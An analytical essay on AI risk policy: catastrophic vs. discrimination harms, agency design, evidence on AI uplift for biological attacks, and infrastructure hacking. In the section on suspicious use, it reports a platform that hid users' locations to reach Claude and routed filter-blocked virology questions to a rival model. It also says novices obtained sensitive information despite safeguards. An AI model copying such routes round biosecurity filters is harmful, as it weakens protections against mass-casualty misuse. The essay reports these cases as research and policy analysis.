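A bill that Anthropic was reportedly showing to members of Congress in October 2026 has a similar gap. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control, and only if that harm exceeded the thresholds in California's SB 53. The government could not use the bill to block a model for unfairly rejecting a million job applicants. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls the bill "remarkably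 self-serving".

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, makes a related complaint in *Slippery slop*. She says Amodei has used apocalyptic warnings to propose that AI companies police themselves, with an antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. This summary is harsh, since Anthropic has also supported state laws. Khan's more useful point is that companies already have to obey laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection. Prosecutors can use these laws now, without waiting for Congress to act or for people to agree on how likely extinction is.

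Some people who warn of catastrophe have nothing to sell. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people expressed more fear in private than in public. Somebody who gives up a well-paid job has little reason to exaggerate how powerful the product is. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition in July for a way to slow development.

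That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but a sincere warning can still draw attention away from discrimination. Whether it does depends on how the public and legislators respond, which researchers have tested in experiments. A gap in a bill is easier to show, because anyone can read the bill.

### What the word "security" leaves out

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. A biased hiring filter involves no adversary, so it can fall outside a security institute's work however much harm it does.

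Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the change could leave a range of harms unaddressed. He also warned that ignoring bias could turn the public against AI, and said it was unclear whether the government planned to give the work to another body.

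Khlaaf thinks the security frame is too narrow even for protecting people from weapons. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that officials have focused on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and overlooked how armies already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. They cite Israeli systems that used personal data to pick targets in Gaza, where many civilians died. Those systems were not general-purpose models, but the paper describes companies offering such models to the American military for similar work.

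Military use of commercial AI models makes privacy more urgent. These models learn from personal information, which attackers can sometimes extract. An army could then find and kill people using data they gave up for targeted advertising. Khlaaf and colleagues also object that a 2023 American executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations, which "effectively" exempted the military's existing uses because almost no model reached it.

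Secrecy makes such uses hard to challenge. Companies keep their models' workings confidential, and armed forces classify how they use the models. Khlaaf and West argue that outsiders therefore cannot scrutinise either. Someone whom a military system wrongly marks as a threat may never learn that the system exists.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht replies that AI poses real risks to national security and that it is good to take them seriously. He would limit the concentration of power by dividing responsibility between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. A focus on catastrophe also doesn't have to lead to secrecy. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, but it makes large developers publish their safety plans. The objection is much stronger against defence ministries, because they can classify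 both what a model did and whom it harmed.

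## The case for pursuing both together

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris named cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-formulated bioweapons as threats that could endanger millions of lives. She also described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not also existential for the man and for the father's family. She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals as well as to humanity.

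*Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) describes a briefing in which a White House official acknowledged that many people wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. The official answered that Harris believed governments "can and must address both categories of harm".

Harris was making a moral claim and a policy claim. The moral claim is that a harm can devastate one person as completely as a catastrophe devastates a country. Few people would dispute that, although it stretches "existential" well beyond extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The policy claim is that governments should work on both kinds of harm at once. This doesn't follow from the moral claim, so it needs practical arguments of its own. A doctor can believe that every patient matters and still treat a heart attack before a broken wrist. The policy claim also doesn't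 depend on the moral one, since somebody who cares only about pandemics might still fund efforts to restore public trust if that would help people follow medical advice.

### Harms with the same causes

One such argument is that the same faults in how companies build and sell AI lead to both kinds of harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe ten challenges that make general-purpose AI hard to manage. Their assessment had guidance from experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated, and it makes no policy recommendations. Several of the challenges bear on bias as well as on bioweapons:

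- Researchers often cannot trace how a model gets from an input to an output. An employer may be unable to find out why a model rejected a woman's application, and a developer cannot guarantee that the model will never help with a pathogen.
- Developers seldom disclose their training data. Auditors need it to look for bias, and biosecurity researchers need it to check whether a developer removed material on biological threats.
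- A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.
- Model developers, application builders, the businesses that use their products and individual users all share responsibility for what a model does, so a victim may not know whom to sue.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuning made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as models without it. A government that paid for better tests could expect to catch more of many kinds of problems.

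Technical research on the two kinds of harm also overlaps. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted the risks they address into eight types. The most common type was errors caused by noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers dealt with extinction. Many of the techniques serve several purposes. For example, making a model resist inputs designed to fool it could protect a face-recognition system from impostors and stop a chatbot from helping a would-be poisoner. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also worry that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, those who doubt that AI will end humanity may resist safety measures altogether.

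For their review, they searched for papers containing variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", with no term for fairness or bias, and ended the search on the day of Harris's speech. The review therefore shows that safety research is broad, but it is much weaker evidence about its overlap with research on discrimination.

Harms that share a cause may also need different remedies. Explaining a model's outputs would help a rejected job applicant but wouldn't discourage an attacker, who intends the harm. Many hiring filters are simple programs unrelated to frontier models. The case for pursuing both together is strongest where many products are built on one general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues say a small number of such models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education.

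### Slow harms that make an attack worse

The idea that slow harms feed into larger ones comes from an older dispute between researchers who worried about bias and privacy and researchers who worried about superhuman AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, describe hostility between the two camps. The first called the second's concerns an overblown distraction, while some in the second thought their own problems mattered far more than any others. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They said that policies and collaborations formed now could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could learn from the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

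That literature divides harms by when they might happen, which works poorly here because somebody could attempt a biological attack with today's models. Prunkl and Whittlestone prefer to separate several questions that the near-term and long-term labels combine, including how certain an impact is and how extreme. By those measures, a biological attack is uncertain and extreme, whether it happens next year or in 2050.

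The link between slow harms and attacks is easiest to see in an outbreak. Suppose that each person with a new disease infects three others, and that people who follow health advice pass on 80% fewer infections. If 90% of the population follows the advice, each case leads to 0.84 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. If distrust reduces that share to 60%, each case leads to 1.56 new ones. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would include about 17 people at 90% compliance and about 8,500 at 60%. However, the example assumes the fall in trust. AI would be only one cause of it, alongside politicians who lie and health officials who make mistakes, and the argument holds only if AI is responsible for a large part of the fall.

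Stolen personal data can help an attacker more directly. An engineer at a water company is more likely to open a phishing message that mentions her manager and her daughter's school. A privacy regulator who kept those details from leaking would also make the water supply slightly safer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) expresses such links with a formula from national security planning, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers who might attack and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the damage, including lost trust. Because the terms are multiplied, halving a country's vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the threat. A finance ministry would ask which is cheaper to halve, and the formula can't be used to work that out.

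### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

People who disagree about which harm matters most can still vote for the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. They recommend it when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement won't end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way, and the 2026 letter on DNA screening is similar, since its signatories held very different views of AI.

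Stix and Maas suggest four areas where such agreements might work: rules for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and systems that let authorities steer what citizens see and do. On disinformation, one side may worry about fake videos that target minorities and the other about a society that cannot respond to an emergency, but both could support the same limits on fakes.

They also think a public quarrel among nanotechnologists in the early 2000s, which turned into a caricature of the field, cost the researchers a chance to influence policy. Their examples of success are the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common standards for work on recombinant DNA, and the united group of scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But each of these successful groups was pursuing one fairly specific goal, so the cases are better evidence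 for uniting on a single measure than for a joint programme covering pathogens, hiring and the news.

Such coalitions can break over details. If both sides back compulsory testing of new models, for example, civil rights groups will want the results published so that victims can use them in court, while biosecurity officials will want some kept secret in case they help an attacker. Stix and Maas admit that these agreements are stopgaps, that they may be brittle, and that a careless one may amount to only a vague principle such as "responsible AI development". They would therefore tie each agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests. That makes failure easier to spot, but it also starts the argument over details sooner.

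Some people don't want the alliance. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes Emily Bender's remark that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms, and concedes that the chance of a truce with such critics may be slim. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in automated decisions, is more open to an alliance. It rejects a policy built around artificial general intelligence, but *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says the group takes both current and long-term risks seriously. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposed redrawing the factions so that everyone who wants AI to benefit society would be on one side and people who pursue it for intellectual reasons on the other.

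### Whether the money and time are fixed

Nobody has to choose between addressing the two kinds of harm if money for one doesn't come out of money for the other. The Future of Life Institute (2018) argued that each had its own growing pool of funding, and that these pools hardly overlapped, rather than a share of one "fixed pie". Staff overlapped little as well, because someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms than superintelligence. Harris's speech is consistent with this argument. She announced a new American AI Safety Institute and, separately, a commitment of $200 million from ten philanthropies for purposes including protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

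The institute was describing research funding, though, and it had an interest in reassuring people that its own cause took nothing from theirs. Its claim holds reasonably well for charities and universities, but for governments it holds mostly when a new law brings its own money. A virologist couldn't audit hiring software, but a government could spend her salary on an auditor instead, and a legislature's time is even harder to expand than its budget.

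### A list with no order

Harris's "full spectrum" does not rank the risks it includes. An official with one vacancy to fill probably knows already that pathogens, wrongful arrests and fake videos all matter, but the phrase does not help her decide which of them the new hire should work on.

Sætra and Danaher reply that risk managers routinely deal with very different dangers. They imagine a chemical company whose executives worry about a spill this year and about whether its carbon-heavy business can survive. A sensible board works on both in proportion to each risk. It can reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, stop the activity that causes it, or knowingly tolerate it for now. They also distinguish evaluating a risk from the politics around it, because people may object to a topic based on who benefits from discussing it. A critic could accept that a catastrophe is possible and still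 argue that it gets too much weight.

Their main tool is a risk matrix, a chart that places each danger by likelihood and impact. They tentatively give human extinction a low likelihood and a very high impact, and bias an extremely high likelihood and a smaller impact. Many organisations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If extinction scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and bias scored 5 and 3, the totals would be 5 and 15, and bias would look three times as important. But an impact of 5 might mean billions of deaths, and an impact of 3 a few hundred ruined careers. A matrix helps people see where they disagree, but it isn't enough for dividing a budget. That requires estimates of how much harm each additional pound or dollar would prevent.

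### One body or two

Pursuing both together could mean a single agency with a joint mandate or two agencies with separate mandates. Harris's definition, which puts everything under the word "safety", suggests the first. Stix and Maas lean toward the second, since they don't want the two research communities to merge and expect some projects to interest only one of them.

A joint agency should do better if shared causes matter most. Inspectors who demand a developer's training records to look for pathogen data could check for bias on the same visit, and they might notice that a leak of personal data had made a power company easier to attack. If shared causes do matter most, inspections should regularly find both kinds of problem. If they rarely do, the agency is in effect two departments with one director, and the less popular department is likely to shrink. Britain's institute dropped bias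 from its work in 2025, and it was unclear who would take over, though ministers made that decision and a separate agency could also have lost its funding.

Separate agencies should do better if the work is mostly specialised. Testing a model for pathogen skills requires virologists with security clearance, while a discrimination case requires lawyers and statisticians whose evidence can withstand challenge in open court. Separate agencies would probably examine each harm in more depth but neglect more of the problems that aren't clearly either agency's responsibility. During an outbreak, for example, each might expect the other to deal with fake medical advice. Companies would also have to answer two sets of questions about the same model.

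The *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as misuse. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where they thought uncertainty made careful analysis especially valuable, and aimed to complement broader assessments such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to start with shared technical expertise, access to tools and coordination across fields, and it groups its other proposals by function, such as testing or resilience, rather than by danger. Separate agencies for attacks and slow harms could both use shared resources of this kind, and this compromise seems the easiest to defend. The objection that the two harms need different experts is a strong one against a single agency, but it barely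 applies to two agencies that share a laboratory and a register of incidents.

### Defences spread across society

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, with less effort spent on controlling models and more on making society harder to hurt. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. They argue that drastic measures based on the premise that superintelligence would be uncontrollable would make things much worse.

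*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* defended this view in May 2026, after new worries about AI's cyber and biological abilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper argues that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience puts defences in many places. In a hypothetical comparison, one filter that stops 95% of attempts lets 5% through, while four weaker defences that each stop 60% together let through about 2.6% if they fail independently. If the same attempts get past all four, 40% get through.

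Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For a biological attack, that could mean screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling medicines and strengthening international rules. For a cyberattack, it could mean isolating infected computers and restoring systems from offline backups. For fake media, it could mean teaching people how such content works and correcting it quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists similar goals, including public AI literacy and institutions that can recover from disruption, and calls for companies and governments to work on them at the same time.

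Resilience measures therefore suit attacks and lost trust fairly well. They do much less about discrimination, which has no row of its own in Bengio and colleagues' table of measures. Vaccine stockpiles and offline backups don't help a woman rejected by a discriminatory hiring filter. Addressing both kinds of harm would still require anti-discrimination law and somebody to enforce it.

There is also little evidence that these measures work against AI-related harms, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A weakness in one place can also undo preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, for example, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

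Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have underinvested in resilience because it requires better ordinary policymaking, and because changes across a whole society are harder to justify than a rule for a few AI companies. They warn that governments that put off this work may be forced into harsher and less effective controls on AI. The Federation of American Scientists also wants more resilience, but says it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

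## How much AI raises the risk of a biological attack

The argument for putting biological attacks first depends on AI making them much more likely. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, with mixed results. Novices who use AI models do far better on written virology exercises, but in the largest public laboratory trial, AI barely helped novices finish the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and today's best models are much more capable.

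### Where in an attack AI could help

An attacker has to decide to kill, plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, produce the pathogen and release it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so help matters most at the stage where people usually fail. Suppose a group that has already decided to attack has a 50% chance of planning it well, a 20% chance of acquiring what it needs, a 2% chance of producing the pathogen and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 2,500. An AI model that made the planning perfect would only double the overall chance, while one that raised the chance of production from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten, to 1 in 250.

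Most of the worry is about planning and production. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, says that getting all the information in one answer is starkly different from hunting for the pieces with a search engine. He adds that researchers know less about the operational side of an attack, because most tests cover design and laboratory production. Hailey Wingo, who works on the verification of arms agreements, suspects that help with logistics is a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon, which would mean that most published studies have not focused on the larger near-term risk.

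In a layered defence plan from RAND (2026), Steph Guerra and coauthors distinguish three ways AI might add to the danger: by helping people acquire known weapons, by helping them get round controls on materials, or by producing designs that do not exist in nature. The best evidence is on whether AI helps people acquire known weapons.

### Tests on paper

In a RAND study from January 2024, one of the early controlled exercises, teams posing as attackers planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. Those chatbots are long obsolete, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from the end of 2024, called the existing studies nascent and often speculative.

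The evidence changed in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list. Guessing on a list of five would succeed about once in 32 tries, so low scores are normal. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, and the best model scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions.

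A model's score doesn't show how much a person gains from using it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tried to measure this gain by having some novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help and others without it. Those with the model did notably better. According to the model's *System card*, the developer's report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help. As a precaution, it released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. The evidence for this decision was thin, since trials of this kind had involved as few as 8 to 10 people.

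*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and couldn't ask a colleague, so their scores probably understate what they can do at work. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

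The size of the uplift also depends on what the novices would otherwise use. While preparing to release its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection compared novices using Beam with novices using an existing model, Kimi K3, rather than a search engine. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. This comparison is a sensible way to measure how much uplift one more release adds, but a series of small increases could still add up to a large one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the trial involved no laboratory work and that its results were not statistically significant.

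### Novices in a laboratory

The strongest evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

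Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

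That range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary students into virologists in two months, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

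The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire anything, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

### Why good test scores did not become laboratory success

An expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms, whereas a novice whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An experienced biologist might have caught these errors, but a beginner had little to check them against.

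Some of the skill is also tacit, meaning people learn it by watching and practising and find it hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Heavy users of the models were no more successful at growing cells than light users.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in their computer-based study, where models alone often outperformed novices using models. The novices did not get the most out of the models, but that gap could shrink as people get used to AI or as models do more of the work. The laboratory trial measured what beginners could do with the models available during one summer, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

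Novices may also be the wrong people to study if the most likely attackers have some training. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Professionals can test such suggestions and discard those that fail. The tacit-knowledge objection is much weaker for them because they already have that knowledge.

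### What developers report about newer models

*CB Threat Models* explains the two thresholds Anthropic uses to sort its models. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, for which an attacker would normally need very rare experts.

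Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had probably reached CB-1. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card, reports that in a virology planning trial, people without the model scored an average of 0.27, while those using its most capable setup averaged 0.68. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed the model below CB-2 but called that decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. In September it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of that decision, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May.

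The November results for Mythos 5.2 show how hard this evidence is to interpret. Expert teams used the model on demanding research problems, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would cross it.

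The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides on the release, so its verdicts deserve less weight than a randomised trial with published methods. They are still the best public evidence on current models, and they suggest that AI's help with planning has grown a lot since the summer of 2025. They don't show how many more novices would now succeed in a laboratory. They also don't describe what the public can get, because the version on general sale, Fable 5.2, has biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

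### Designing something new

Chatbots mostly help people use knowledge that already exists. Biological design tools are specialised AI models that predict how a protein folds, propose new molecules or estimate what a mutation does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. These tools are hard for people outside the field to use. A reporter for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and couldn't do much with the results.

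In March 2025 the American National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the AI design tools of the time could design fairly simple toxins but not a self-replicating virus from scratch. A lack of suitable data was one of the main obstacles. Scientists have since used AI models to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and RAND describes this as a powerful warning sign.

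AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, so the broad claim that it cannot design a working virus is false. But this doesn't show that it can design a virus that would cause a human pandemic. Researchers can safely test many designs on a dish of bacteria and keep those that work, but nobody can run a comparable test of how well a new virus spreads among people. The National Academies' point about missing data therefore still applies to human pathogens.

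A second change is in who can use the tools. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that AI agents can increasingly run some design software for a user, and that they let experts try far more designs than before. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that an agent and a design tool may together have abilities that testers would miss if they examined each alone.

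### Suspicious use so far

There is little evidence of people actually using AI to pursue biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support such weapons. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

In one case, a platform serving virologists hid its users' locations to reach Claude. One user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the platform's developers arranged for a competitor's model to answer the questions Claude refused. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The filter limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which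 helped mostly with clerical tasks.

The safeguards blocked less of the work in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter allowed this partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely without interruption. Their projects had plausible medical aims, and no filter can reliably distinguish painkiller research from work on a poison based on the request alone.

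Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude. A 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic can see only its own service, so it can't tell from these cases how common such work is or what people do with models they download. Most uplift studies focus on lone amateurs, but the people in these cases already had laboratories and training, which suggests that amateurs are only part of the problem.

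### Why sceptics expect few attacks

Biological attacks are very rare, only partly because expertise is scarce. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields each year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001. As Amodei also argues, the same person seldom has both the motive and the skill to carry out an attack.

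The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It then turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and released it so badly that 14 people died instead of hundreds or thousands. Sceptics say this shows how much can go wrong even for a determined and well-funded group. David Manheim, who founded an organisation that works on resilience to extreme risks, points in Transformer to the botched release, which was partly a failure of planning. An AI model might have helped with the planning, so the case doesn't clearly favour either side.

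The laboratory trial partly supports the sceptics on tacit skill. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Far more of them failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus. Practical skill is a real barrier, but experts are not very good at judging which tasks it makes difficult.

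The sceptics' best evidence is that biological attacks have been rare. But some people may never have tried because they knew they would fail. If AI removed the barrier that stopped them, the past record would be a weaker guide to future risk, though nobody has shown that many such people exist.

### What forecasters expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The institute published the experts' median answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

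| What the experts assumed | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against tricking models and compulsory checks on DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

A yearly chance of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and a yearly chance of 1.5% adds up to about 14%. The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, but the last row applies only to the influenza scenario, not to the 1.5% figure.

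Most of the experts expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030, but SecureBio and the institute found that o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate of a 1.5% annual risk if AI reached that score should not be read as the current risk. They estimated a higher risk for that score than for half of non-experts being able to make a live virus, which would be far more dangerous. They may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would have many other abilities too, but o3 passed without them.

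The institute checked some of this by asking 77 forecasters to predict the result of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the central tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, the median estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and only nine people raised their estimates.

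Forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The question also counted accidental leaks from laboratories, so even an accurate answer would overstate the chance of an attack.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk from lone attackers alone. If AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them design worrying attack plans, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Hong and colleagues saw no rise in full completion of an easier version of the laboratory work, so the mid-2025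 models don't appear to have enabled that many more graduates to make such a virus.

### A trial that could change minds

The most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the results of such a trial would change their estimates of outbreak risk. The median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. The forecasters expected much lower success rates with AI, 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

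A trial the size of the first could easily detect a rise from 5% to 25%, since by a standard calculation about 50 people in each group would give an 80% chance of finding it. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with the same chance would take about 430 in each group. A small trial that found no significant difference would therefore not rule out a doubling, and the two sides would still disagree about whether a doubling matters. Researchers should also include people with some laboratory training and ask participants to carry out the steps as a single project, still with a harmless virus.

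The case for treating chatbots as a major new source of biological danger would be much weaker if a large trial of this kind found that trained people gained little from current models. If novices began to succeed in large numbers, it would be hard to keep arguing that the need for tacit skill protects the public. Even if a trial settled the argument about ability, estimates of how likely an attack is could still vary widely, because no laboratory can measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

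## How much AI raises the risk to critical infrastructure

Researchers who study AI-assisted biological attacks rely mostly on tests and forecasts, because no such attack is known to have happened. By contrast, hackers have attacked infrastructure such as power companies, pipelines and hospitals for more than a decade, and since 2025 investigators have found some of them using AI. AI clearly helps attackers break into more organisations, faster and with less skill. But investigators have not publicly confirmed any case in which an AI-enabled attack damaged equipment or cut off power or water.

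### Offices and pumps

A water company's office network handles email, bills and staff records. Its control systems, which engineers call operational technology, include the small computers that start pumps and open valves. An attacker in the office network can steal customers' bank details, while one who controls the pumps can leave a town without water. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security firm Frenos, says the worst outcome is a physical process running in a state that nobody in the control room can see.

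Moving from a company's office network to the one that controls its pumps is hard. Many companies separate the two networks, and an intruder has to learn how each plant works because plants differ. Safety devices can stop a machine from going past its limits, and staff can often switch to manual control. In February 2020, as Hammer recounts in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) spread from an American gas operator's office network to its control network. It locked the screens that operators watch but did not affect the controllers.
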